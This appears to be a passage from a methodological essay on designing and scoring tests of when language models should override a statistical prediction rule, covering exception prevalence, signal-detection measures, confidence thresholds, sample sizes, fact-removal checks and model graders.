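It is hard to predict whether seeing the rule will help. In the experiments by Ashok and colleagues, GPT-5.2's error fell from .271 when it made its own forecasts to .167 when it corrected a statistical forecast by the best of six methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained nothing, with errors of .108 and .110. Neither result shows whether seeing the rule's figure would keep a model from reacting to a colorful detail. A direct test would compare the model's forecasts on the pseudo-exceptions when it sees only the text with its forecasts when it sees both the rule and the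 text.

The track record should consist of totals, such as "of the last 1,000 people to whom the rule gave about .90, 897 went." In the experiment described in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models instead saw ten predictions by an algorithm and ten by a human expert, with the outcomes, and then bet $100 on one of the two. Ten cases are enough to reveal a large difference, but a rule that is right 75 percent of the time has about a one in four chance of getting at least nine out of ten right.

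A model that saw ten earlier professors might also copy the outcome of the most similar one instead of learning how reliable the rule is. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that when models decided requests such as refunds under a written policy, seeing similar past cases shifted their answers toward the recorded decisions. In close calls, the shift for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was tens of percentage points if the past cases closely resembled the new one.

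A rule's good track record may not be enough to make people rely on it. Sieck and Arkes let participants consult an equation that correctly classified 77 percent of prospective jurors by their attitude to physician-assisted suicide. Participants seldom looked at it and did worse than the equation. Telling them the outcomes didn't make them less overconfident, and neither did ordinary feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Only an enhanced version of that feedback made them rely more on the equation. This suggests adding a variant of the test in which the model is told how its own overrides turned out on an earlier batch, for instance that it departed from the rule 40 times and was right in 15.

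Testers could warn the model that about 1 file in 100 contains a fact that should reverse the rule's prediction, then change the figure to 1 in 5 in a second version. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a similar comparison between common and rare diseases to detect base-rate neglect without asking people to calculate anything. The doctor's report of a cast should lead the model to override the rule under either warning, but office gossip about a broken leg should count for less when exceptions are rare. If the model also disregards the doctor's report, it has probably treated the warning as an order to follow the rule.

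A change that prevents one error can easily cause the other. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians whose first answer was wrong adopted a model's correct advice 34 percent of the time when it had no supporting citation and 77 percent of the time when it had one. But physicians whose first answer was right resisted wrong advice 92 percent of the time without a supporting citation and only 35 percent of the time with one. A warning or a track record could likewise make a model follow the rule more often in every kind of case, including genuine exceptions.

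The wording of the instructions needs to vary too. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (2026) reports 44,000 simulations in which models scored patients' risk of hospitalization. Adding clinically insignificant details shifted the scores in nearly every setting. Instructions written in a clinical style reduced the effect somewhat, while instructions that stressed logic increased it. With only one set of instructions, a tester could easily mistake an effect of the wording for a property of the model.

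### How many ordinary cases

Most benchmarks contain about as many exceptions as ordinary cases, or only exceptions. This design is efficient for studying missed exceptions but estimates false overrides poorly. In the earlier worked example, a judge who caught every exception could tolerate a false override rate of only about 2 percent in ordinary cases. If a model makes no false overrides in 100 ordinary cases, its true rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

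A better set would have perhaps 200 genuine exceptions and 3,000 files without a decisive fact. If the model caught 90 percent of the exceptions, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. For a false-override rate of 2 percent, the margin would be about half a point. Most of the 3,000 should be ordinary files, with pseudo-exceptions and near misses as separate groups, because the error rates of the three probably differ.

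Testers should give the model each file in a separate conversation, so that it can't learn from the other files how common exceptions are. They can then calculate what the same error rates would mean at any prevalence. They should also run some long sessions of 1,000 consecutive files, ten of them with a decisive fact, because a model might stop looking after hundreds of uneventful files. Making half the files in a session exceptions would cause a different problem, because a rule with a 90 percent record would then be right less than half the time, and a sensible model would stop trusting it.

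Asking about each file several times is worthwhile because models don't always give the same answer. Li and colleagues collected seven answers per version. But repeated answers about one professor don't show how the model would judge other professors, so they can't make up for a shortage of files.

Human participants should read the same files as the models, under the same conditions. Unlike a model, a person remembers the previous case, so human participants should always see exceptions at a realistic rate. If 200 people each read 100 files, including one genuine exception, the test will yield 200 judgments of genuine exceptions and 19,800 of other files. No participant should see two versions of the same item. Participants also should not have helped to label the items, as the human raters in CORE-100 had.

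The results of even a careful comparison with humans will depend on the setting. Raji and Liu (2025) warn that an experiment's design can bias people who are shown a prediction, and so change how much the prediction seems to help. A volunteer who risks nothing by leaving a violent man rated low risk may behave differently from a probation officer. The comparison group should therefore include people who do such work, though they won't face the same consequences in an experiment as they do on the job.

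### Long files and familiar cases

The decisive sentence is easy to spot in a file of only a few sentences. Real case notes run to many pages, so the same two sentences should also appear in files of about 500, 5,000 and 50,000 words, near the beginning, in the middle and near the end. In Dr-CiK, giving a Gemini model only the relevant evidence cut its error roughly in half, but giving it the full documents that contained this evidence made its forecasts worse than giving it neither.

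When a model misses an exception in a long file, such as a leg in a cast, the tester should ask in a new conversation whether the file mentions a recent injury. If the model then finds the cast, it was able to find the fact. In the original test, it either didn't look for such facts without prompting or noticed the cast and gave it too little weight.

Long files can also hide the effect of a colorful detail. In the psychiatric simulations, the shift in risk scores leveled off after a few irrelevant details. Adding one more to a 50,000-word file might change nothing, because the file already contains hundreds and the model's answer was already skewed before the addition. Measuring the effect of a single detail therefore requires the short files.

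The test can't use Professor X's broken leg, because the example has been in the literature since 1957 and probably appears many times in any large model's training data. *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes research suggesting that models answer medical questions partly by recognizing familiar patterns. A model that has merely learned to associate broken legs with exceptions would do well on the decisive version but would probably fail the near miss, which is another reason to include one.

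New items should involve different people, predictions and mishaps, and the testers should keep some of them private. Li and colleagues recorded a digital fingerprint of their scenarios before running any model, which proves that nobody changed the items after seeing the answers. If the background comes from real records, replacing names and shifting dates, as Tang and colleagues did, makes it harder for a model to recall what happened, though they caution that it may still recognize the numbers.

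### Planted facts and real files

Testers who construct their own cases know which fact is decisive and can change it without changing anything else. However, they have to invent the temptations, which may be weaker than real ones. Dr-CiK offers some evidence of this. Its 80 tasks with real, unedited data and expert-written notes proved harder than those adapted from older benchmarks, where much of the data was synthetic or adjusted to fit the notes.

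Real case files have known outcomes and naturally include details that tempt a reader to make an unwarranted exception, but they contain few genuine exceptions. If 1 percent of files contained one, someone would have to read about 5,000 files to find 50, far more than the 113 parole hearings that Laqueur and Copus studied.

Researchers could find genuine exceptions with much less reading by starting with the rule's mistakes. Suppose 50 of 5,000 files contain genuine exceptions, and the rule is wrong in all of those and in 10 percent of the rest. It would then be wrong in 545 files. Readers could go through these files mixed with 545 in which the rule was right, without knowing which were which. They would mark any fact that seemed decisive, by the same standard as in the constructed cases. They would read about a fifth of the files and find nearly all the exceptions. The facts they marked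 in files where the rule was right would be good candidates for natural pseudo-exceptions. Estimating how often a model overrides the rule would still require a random sample, because the rule's mistakes would be heavily overrepresented among the files they read.

Whether an exception was genuine would be less certain in real case files than in constructed cases. A file might say that a parolee was too ill to leave his bed, but the doctor who wrote it might have been wrong, or the parolee might have recovered in a month when the prediction covered three years.

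A compromise is to plant the matched sentences in real files. The background would then have the length, repetition and stray detail of genuine notes, while the testers would still know what they had added. Someone would have to check that the planted sentences didn't contradict the rest of the file, for example by putting a man in a chest-to-ankle cast on a day when the notes record him jogging. If a planted sentence added a decisive fact, the file's original outcome would also no longer apply.

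The constructed cases should come first, because they are cheaper and a model that fails them is unlikely to be safe with real files. A model that does well should then move to real files with nothing planted in them. If its overrides make predictions worse there, the first place to look for the reason is the natural pseudo-exceptions the readers marked.

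## How to score a test

A test like this produces two error rates for each model, one for genuine exceptions and one for all other files. Combining them into a single accuracy figure can rank the worse model first.

### Two models

Suppose model A catches 95 percent of genuine exceptions and makes false overrides in 10 percent of ordinary cases. Model B catches 70 percent of the exceptions but makes false overrides in 1 percent of ordinary cases. On a balanced test, with as many exceptions as ordinary cases, A is correct 92.5 percent of the time and B 84.5 percent.

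The table shows each model's results on 10,000 files. As in the earlier worked example, 1 percent of cases are genuine exceptions, and the rule is right in 75 percent of ordinary cases and none of the exceptions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions corrected | 95 | 70 |
| False overrides | 990 | 99 |
| Net correct predictions lost to false overrides | 495 | about 50 |
| Overall change in correct predictions | −400 | +20 |

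A makes the predictions considerably worse and B makes them slightly better. Selectivity has the same problem as balanced accuracy, because it weights both errors equally. It is .85 for A and .69 for B.

The single figure is still misleading when the test contains a realistic share of exceptions. If 1 percent of the files are exceptions, B responds correctly to 98.7 percent of all files, while a model that never overrides the rule responds correctly to 99 percent. B scores lower even though it improves on the rule. The figure counts the two errors equally, but a missed exception here loses a whole correct prediction, and a false override loses only half of one on average.

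It is better to publish both rates and use the override formula to calculate the change in accuracy at several prevalences. B improves accuracy if more than about 0.7 percent of cases are exceptions, while A improves it only if more than 5 percent are. A becomes the better choice at about 15 percent.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A and B are more alike than their error rates suggest. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, helps explain why. It assumes that each file gives the model some evidence for an exception, and that the model overrides the rule when this evidence exceeds a threshold. Genuine exceptions give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, so any threshold leads to some errors.

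Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. The threshold, *c*, is zero when it lies midway between the averages and positive when the model requires more evidence than that. If *h* is the share of exceptions caught and *f* is the false-override rate:

d′ = z(*h*) − z(*f*)

*c* = −½ · [z(*h*) + z(*f*)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(.95) is 1.64, z(.50) is 0 and z(.10) is −1.28.

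| | *h* | *f* | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | .95 | .10 | 2.9 | −0.2 |
| Model B | .70 | .01 | 2.9 | +0.9 |

The models are about equally good at telling exceptions from ordinary cases, but A overrides on weaker evidence. With a threshold strict enough to reduce its false overrides to 1 percent, A would still catch about 73 percent of the exceptions, slightly more than B.

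Real models can get similar scores while making opposite errors. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that scored .65 and .64 in balanced accuracy on a test of when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

A bad threshold should be much easier to correct than poor sensitivity, because telling a model to be more careful can make it override less often without teaching it which facts are decisive. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight types of standing instruction. Of the variation that other factors did not explain, the type of instruction accounted for 29 percent in the threshold for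 refusing and 8 percent in sensitivity. Clearer instructions made models more likely to refuse but not reliably better at telling which requests were unsafe.

Refusing a request differs from overriding a rule. The labels were also imperfect. A small language model assigned most of them, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on only 69 percent of 105 replies. The result still fits what Li and colleagues found on CORE-100, where most prompts left selectivity roughly unchanged.

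Training can also move the threshold alone. Dong and colleagues pushed copies of four models toward acting, then trained the original models to imitate those copies. The original models became more ready to act, with no significant change in sensitivity. On other tests, balanced accuracy rose where a model had been too cautious, and mostly fell or stayed about the same where it had been too ready to act. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity, and accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 points, but the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

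So a warning that exceptions are rare might be enough to fix model A, although a model can also overreact to such a warning. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), open models were told how common AI texts were, then judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Models trained only to predict text adjusted too little to this figure, and most of those trained further as assistants adjusted too much. Some models' answers also tended to rank the texts in the wrong order, which changing the threshold can't fix.

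The two proposed warnings, that 1 file in 100 or 1 in 5 contains a decisive fact, allow a similar check. The prior odds of an exception are about 25 times as high under the second warning (1:4) as under the first (1:99). If testers ask how likely a particular file is to contain a decisive fact, the odds implied by the model's answer should also be about 25 times as high under the second warning.

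Sensitivity is also an imperfect score, because its formula assumes that the evidence varies equally among exceptions and ordinary cases. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three small models on factual questions and found that the evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 42 conditions. The spread for incorrect answers was often about .6 times the spread for correct ones. If the spread for ordinary cases were likewise .6 times the spread for exceptions in model A, reducing its false overrides to 1 percent would leave it catching about 85 percent of exceptions instead of 73. A would then be much better than B, despite having almost the same d′. Testers can check whether the spreads differ by asking for probabilities and calculating both error rates at several cutoffs.

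Sensitivity (d′) is also infinite for a model that makes no errors. The usual correction, which Gupta and Tanwisuth used, adds half a case to each count and a whole case to each total. With it, Claude Opus 5.5, which rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones, would have a d′ of about 4.9. A perfect record on 700 designs of each kind would give 6.4, so at this level d′ depends partly on the size of the test.

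### How common the temptations are

A false-override rate measured on constructed files may not apply to real ones, because it depends on how many of the files contain a tempting detail. If *q* is the share that do, *f*₁ is the false-override rate in those files and *f*₀ is the rate in the rest, the overall rate is:

*f* = *q* · *f*₁ + (1 − *q*) · *f*₀

Suppose a model makes false overrides in 15 percent of files with a tempting detail and 0.5 percent of files without one. If 5 percent of real files contain such a detail, the overall false-override rate is 1.2 percent. But tempting details can be much more common. In the sociologist's invented records, 31 percent of the professors had complained that films no longer moved them, which would raise the rate to 5 percent. In the worked example, a judge who catches every exception breaks even at a false-override rate of about 2 percent. Even if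 this model caught every exception, it would do harm if more than about 10 percent of files contained a tempting detail.

To estimate *q*, people need to read a random sample of real files and mark the details that would tempt them to override. The details used to measure *f*₁ should resemble the ones they mark.

The formula treats a file with one tempting detail the same as a file with ten. If each detail independently had a 2 percent chance of causing a false override, a file with ten would have an 18 percent chance of one. The true figure may well be lower, since the effect of irrelevant details in the psychiatric simulations leveled off after the first few.

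The share of exceptions caught also depends on which kinds of exceptions the test files contain. A model may detect nearly every hip cast but only half the expired passports, so testers should weight each kind by how often it occurs in real files.

### Scoring a probability

When the model gives a probability as well as a yes-or-no answer, testers can compare it with the rule's:

shift = ln (model's odds / rule's odds)

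The correct shift is the logarithm of the fact's likelihood ratio, which is −5.3 for the cast and −0.29 for the remark about films. The table shows three answers the model might give after reading that remark, when the rule's probability is .90.

| Model's answer | Shift | Compared with the correct shift | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| .87 | −0.3 | About right | He goes |
| .60 | −1.8 | 6 times too large | He goes |
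| .40 | −2.6 | 9 times too large | He stays home |

Percentage points would be a less consistent measure, because the same remark should lower a probability of .90 by 3 points but a probability of .50 by 7.

The correct shift is uncertain. The remark's likelihood ratio, estimated from the sociologist's 750 cases, is somewhere between .56 and 1.01, so testers should accept any answer from .83 to .90. This range is based on counted outcomes, unlike panel-based credit. Nobody has such records for decisive facts, but the raters' standard was that at most 20 in 100 people with such a fact would still go, so testers should accept any answer up to .20.

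A model may disagree with the rule whatever the text says, so testers should subtract its shift in the neutral version from its shift in the version with the remark. The difference is the effect of the remark.

Calculating the shift from the model's probabilities avoids a problem with asking it for the likelihood ratio directly. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that a model asked for the log of this ratio gave inflated weights, often in the wrong direction. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) also compares changes in models' probabilities with Bayes' theorem, and finds that larger and more capable models are more consistent with it, at least before any training as assistants.

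Real files come with outcomes, so predictions on them can also be scored in two other common ways. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is better for both, and it is useful to compare the model's score with the rule's score on the same files.

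A single outcome is a very poor guide to whether a model handled a pseudo-exception well. About 13 in 100 professors who make the remark about films will stay home anyway. If this professor is one of them, a model that made a false override and answered .10 gets a Brier score of .01, while a model that correctly answered .87 gets a much worse .76.

Averaging over outcomes removes the problem, but only with a large sample. Because the correct answer of .87 is so close to the rule's .90, testers would need about 2,200 professors who had made the remark to have even a 50 percent chance of finding a statistically clear difference in Brier scores. The shift shows whether a model overreacted in a single file, so testers should score pseudo-exceptions on the shift and use outcomes to judge the model's overall performance.

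Outcome scores can also detect needless doubt about ordinary cases, which a count of overrides misses. Suppose the rule correctly gives every ordinary professor a .90 chance of going, and a model lowers all of these to .80 out of general caution. The model also recognizes every broken leg and gives those professors .04. It makes no false overrides and misses no exceptions. But if 1 percent of the professors have broken legs, its average Brier score is .099, slightly worse than the rule's .097, because doubting the ordinary professors adds more error than spotting the exceptions removes.

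The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If a model gives a professor in a hip cast zero chance of going to the movies and a friend drives him there, the model gets an infinitely bad score. Testers who use the log score should decide in advance to count answers below .01 as .01 and answers above .99 as .99.

### Accepting only confident overrides

Meehl suggested recording how often clinicians were right when they felt surer than usual. For a language model, this could become a procedure for deciding which overrides to accept:

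1. Give the model a set of files with known answers and record its confidence in each override.
2. For each possible confidence level, calculate how accuracy would change if only overrides above that level counted, at the prevalence expected in use.
3. Choose the best level and fix it.
4. Give the model new files. Accept its overrides above the chosen level, and keep the rule's prediction everywhere else.
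5. Measure the gain on the new files only.

The new files are essential because one of the levels will probably look better by luck than it really is. The next table gives invented results for model A, assuming its confidence rises with the strength of the evidence. The last column gives the change in correct predictions per 10,000 files, under the same assumptions as before.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Exceptions caught | False-override rate | Accepted overrides that were right | Change in correct predictions |
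|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 10% | 32% | −400 |
| 70% | 85% | 3% | 42% | −63 |
| 90% | 73% | 1% | 57% | +23 |
| 95% | 57% | 0.3% | 74% | +42 |
| 99% | 43% | 0.1% | 86% | +39 |

The best confidence level in the table misses more than 40 percent of the exceptions, which fits Meehl's later view that people should override only in the clearest cases. The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate for the procedure to work. Only 57 percent of the overrides accepted at the 90 percent level are right, but the procedure still works because the model's more confident overrides are right more often.

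That last condition may not hold. *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis* (Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) measured the confidence of nine open models on multiple-choice questions as the probability each gave to its chosen answer. All nine were overconfident. The chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one ranged from 50 to 73 percent, and was below 60 percent for six models. If model A's confidence were unrelated to whether its overrides were right, a stricter level would reject good and bad overrides in the same proportion, so the model's losses would shrink but it would never beat the rule.

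Those were exam questions, and newer models may do better. Testers could also try other measures of confidence, such as the size of the shift or how many of seven repeated answers were overrides.

If exceptions are common, a few files may be enough to set the level. On five tests of when to act, Dong and colleagues found that pushing five models toward acting lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and test. When they used 50 labeled examples from each test to choose the direction and strength of the push, it fell in only one. But if only 1 percent of files contain a genuine exception, a random sample of 50 would include none about 60 percent of the time. The calibration files should therefore include extra exceptions, and the results should be reweighted to the expected prevalence.

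### How many cases are enough

If a model's true false-override rate is *f*, the chance that it makes no false overrides in *n* independent files is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a rate of 2 percent and 150 files, this is .98¹⁵⁰, or just under 5 percent. Observing no false overrides in 150 files therefore rules out rates above about 2 percent with 95 percent confidence. For *n* files with no false overrides, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

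The test has to be much larger when exceptions are rarer. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, the break-even rate for a rule that is 75 percent accurate is about 0.2 percent, and ruling out higher rates takes 1,500 files with no false overrides. The test also has to be larger if the model makes errors. Keeping the upper limit at 2 percent takes about 240 files with one false override and about 525 with five.

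The uncertainty in the overall gain shows which files are worth adding. Model B gains about 20 correct predictions per 10,000 files. The table gives the approximate 95 percent margin of error for that gain at different test sizes.

| Genuine exceptions | Ordinary files | Margin of error for B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | ±97 |
| 200 | 3,000 | ±19 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | ±18 |
| 200 | 10,000 | ±12 |

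A balanced test of 200 files can't show whether B helps. With 200 exceptions and 3,000 ordinary files, the result's margin of error just excludes zero. Adding another 800 exceptions would barely narrow it, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty concerns false overrides.

These figures assume that the files are independent, but five versions of one professor's evening are not. Li and colleagues handled this by bootstrapping whole scenarios. They drew 10,000 new sets of scenarios at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and kept all the versions and answers for each scenario together. The spread of the results across these sets gave the margin of error.

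### Removing the cited fact

A model can make a correct override for a bad reason. Suppose a file contains both the professor's broken leg and his gloomy remark about films, and the model predicts that he will stay home, giving the leg as its reason. Removing one of the two facts and asking again in a new conversation helps to test whether the prediction depended on the leg.

| Fact removed | The override persists | The override disappears |
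|---|---|---|
| The broken leg, which the model cited | Something else was enough to cause it | The leg was necessary |
| The remark, which it did not cite | The remark was not necessary | The remark played a part |

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation "unsound" if it cites a fact that had no influence and "incomplete" if it omits one that did. The first row of the table tests for unsound explanations and the second row for incomplete ones. Luo and colleagues added answer hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. On a scale where 1 means the explanation always mentioned the hint, one small model scored .23 and another .12.

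They then removed every fact that wasn't credited in the model's explanation and asked the model again. The correlation between a fact's effect on the answer and how often it was credited in the explanation rose from .27 to .87 in one model and from .34 to .92 in the other. The same method could be used to filter overrides, accepting one only if the model repeats it after the facts missing from its explanation are removed.

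Explanations are still worth collecting. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) showed five models another model's answer to a question and asked them to predict its answer to a similar one. Across the 18 models being predicted, also showing the explanation eliminated 11 to 37 percent of the wrong predictions. But roughly 5 to 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

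In the constructed cases, the version with a neutral sentence serves as the file with the fact removed. Real notes are harder to edit because a broken leg may also show up in a prescription, a nurse's note and a canceled tennis booking, all of which must be removed. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes checks that either delete the words a model lists as important or replace them with a visible mark. Deletion seems safer here, since a visible mark might itself lead the model to treat the case as unusual.

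Removing a decisive fact can also fail to reveal its influence if another decisive fact remains. If the professor has a broken leg and is in a hospital 500 miles away, removing either fact alone should leave the prediction unchanged, even if the model used both. The tester then has to remove both.

### When another model does the grading

If the model has to put its prediction on a fixed line, a simple program can count the overrides. It is harder to score free-text reports or identify which facts an explanation cites. Researchers often give this work to another language model, whose errors then affect the results. For example, GPT-5.4 graded poorly when Li and colleagues' grading instructions described a constraint that no longer applied.

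Even a fairly accurate grader can badly distort a low error rate. Suppose model B makes false overrides in 1 percent of ordinary files. The grader recognizes 95 percent of them but also mistakes 3 percent of the other replies for overrides. The reported rate is then .01 × .95 + .99 × .03, or 3.9 percent, and B appears to do more harm than good.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction. If *s* is the share of real overrides that the grader recognizes and *t* is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves alone:

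corrected rate = (reported rate + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

In this example, the correction gives (.039 + .97 − 1) / (.95 + .97 − 1), which is the true 1 percent. But *s* and *t* have to be estimated from replies that people have labeled. If *t* came from 200 such replies, the corrected rate would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, far too wide to show whether B is below break-even. A margin of half a point would take more than 5,000 labels.

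People could save time by checking all the replies that the grader marks as overrides, about 118 in 3,000 ordinary files, instead of reading every reply. They should also read a sample of the other replies to estimate how many overrides the grader missed.

Using one correction for every model is risky. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), two graders marked two models' answers to biology questions, and both graders were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order. A grader's accuracy might also differ between a model that writes long, hedged reports and one that writes short ones, so testers should check the grader against human labels for each model separately.
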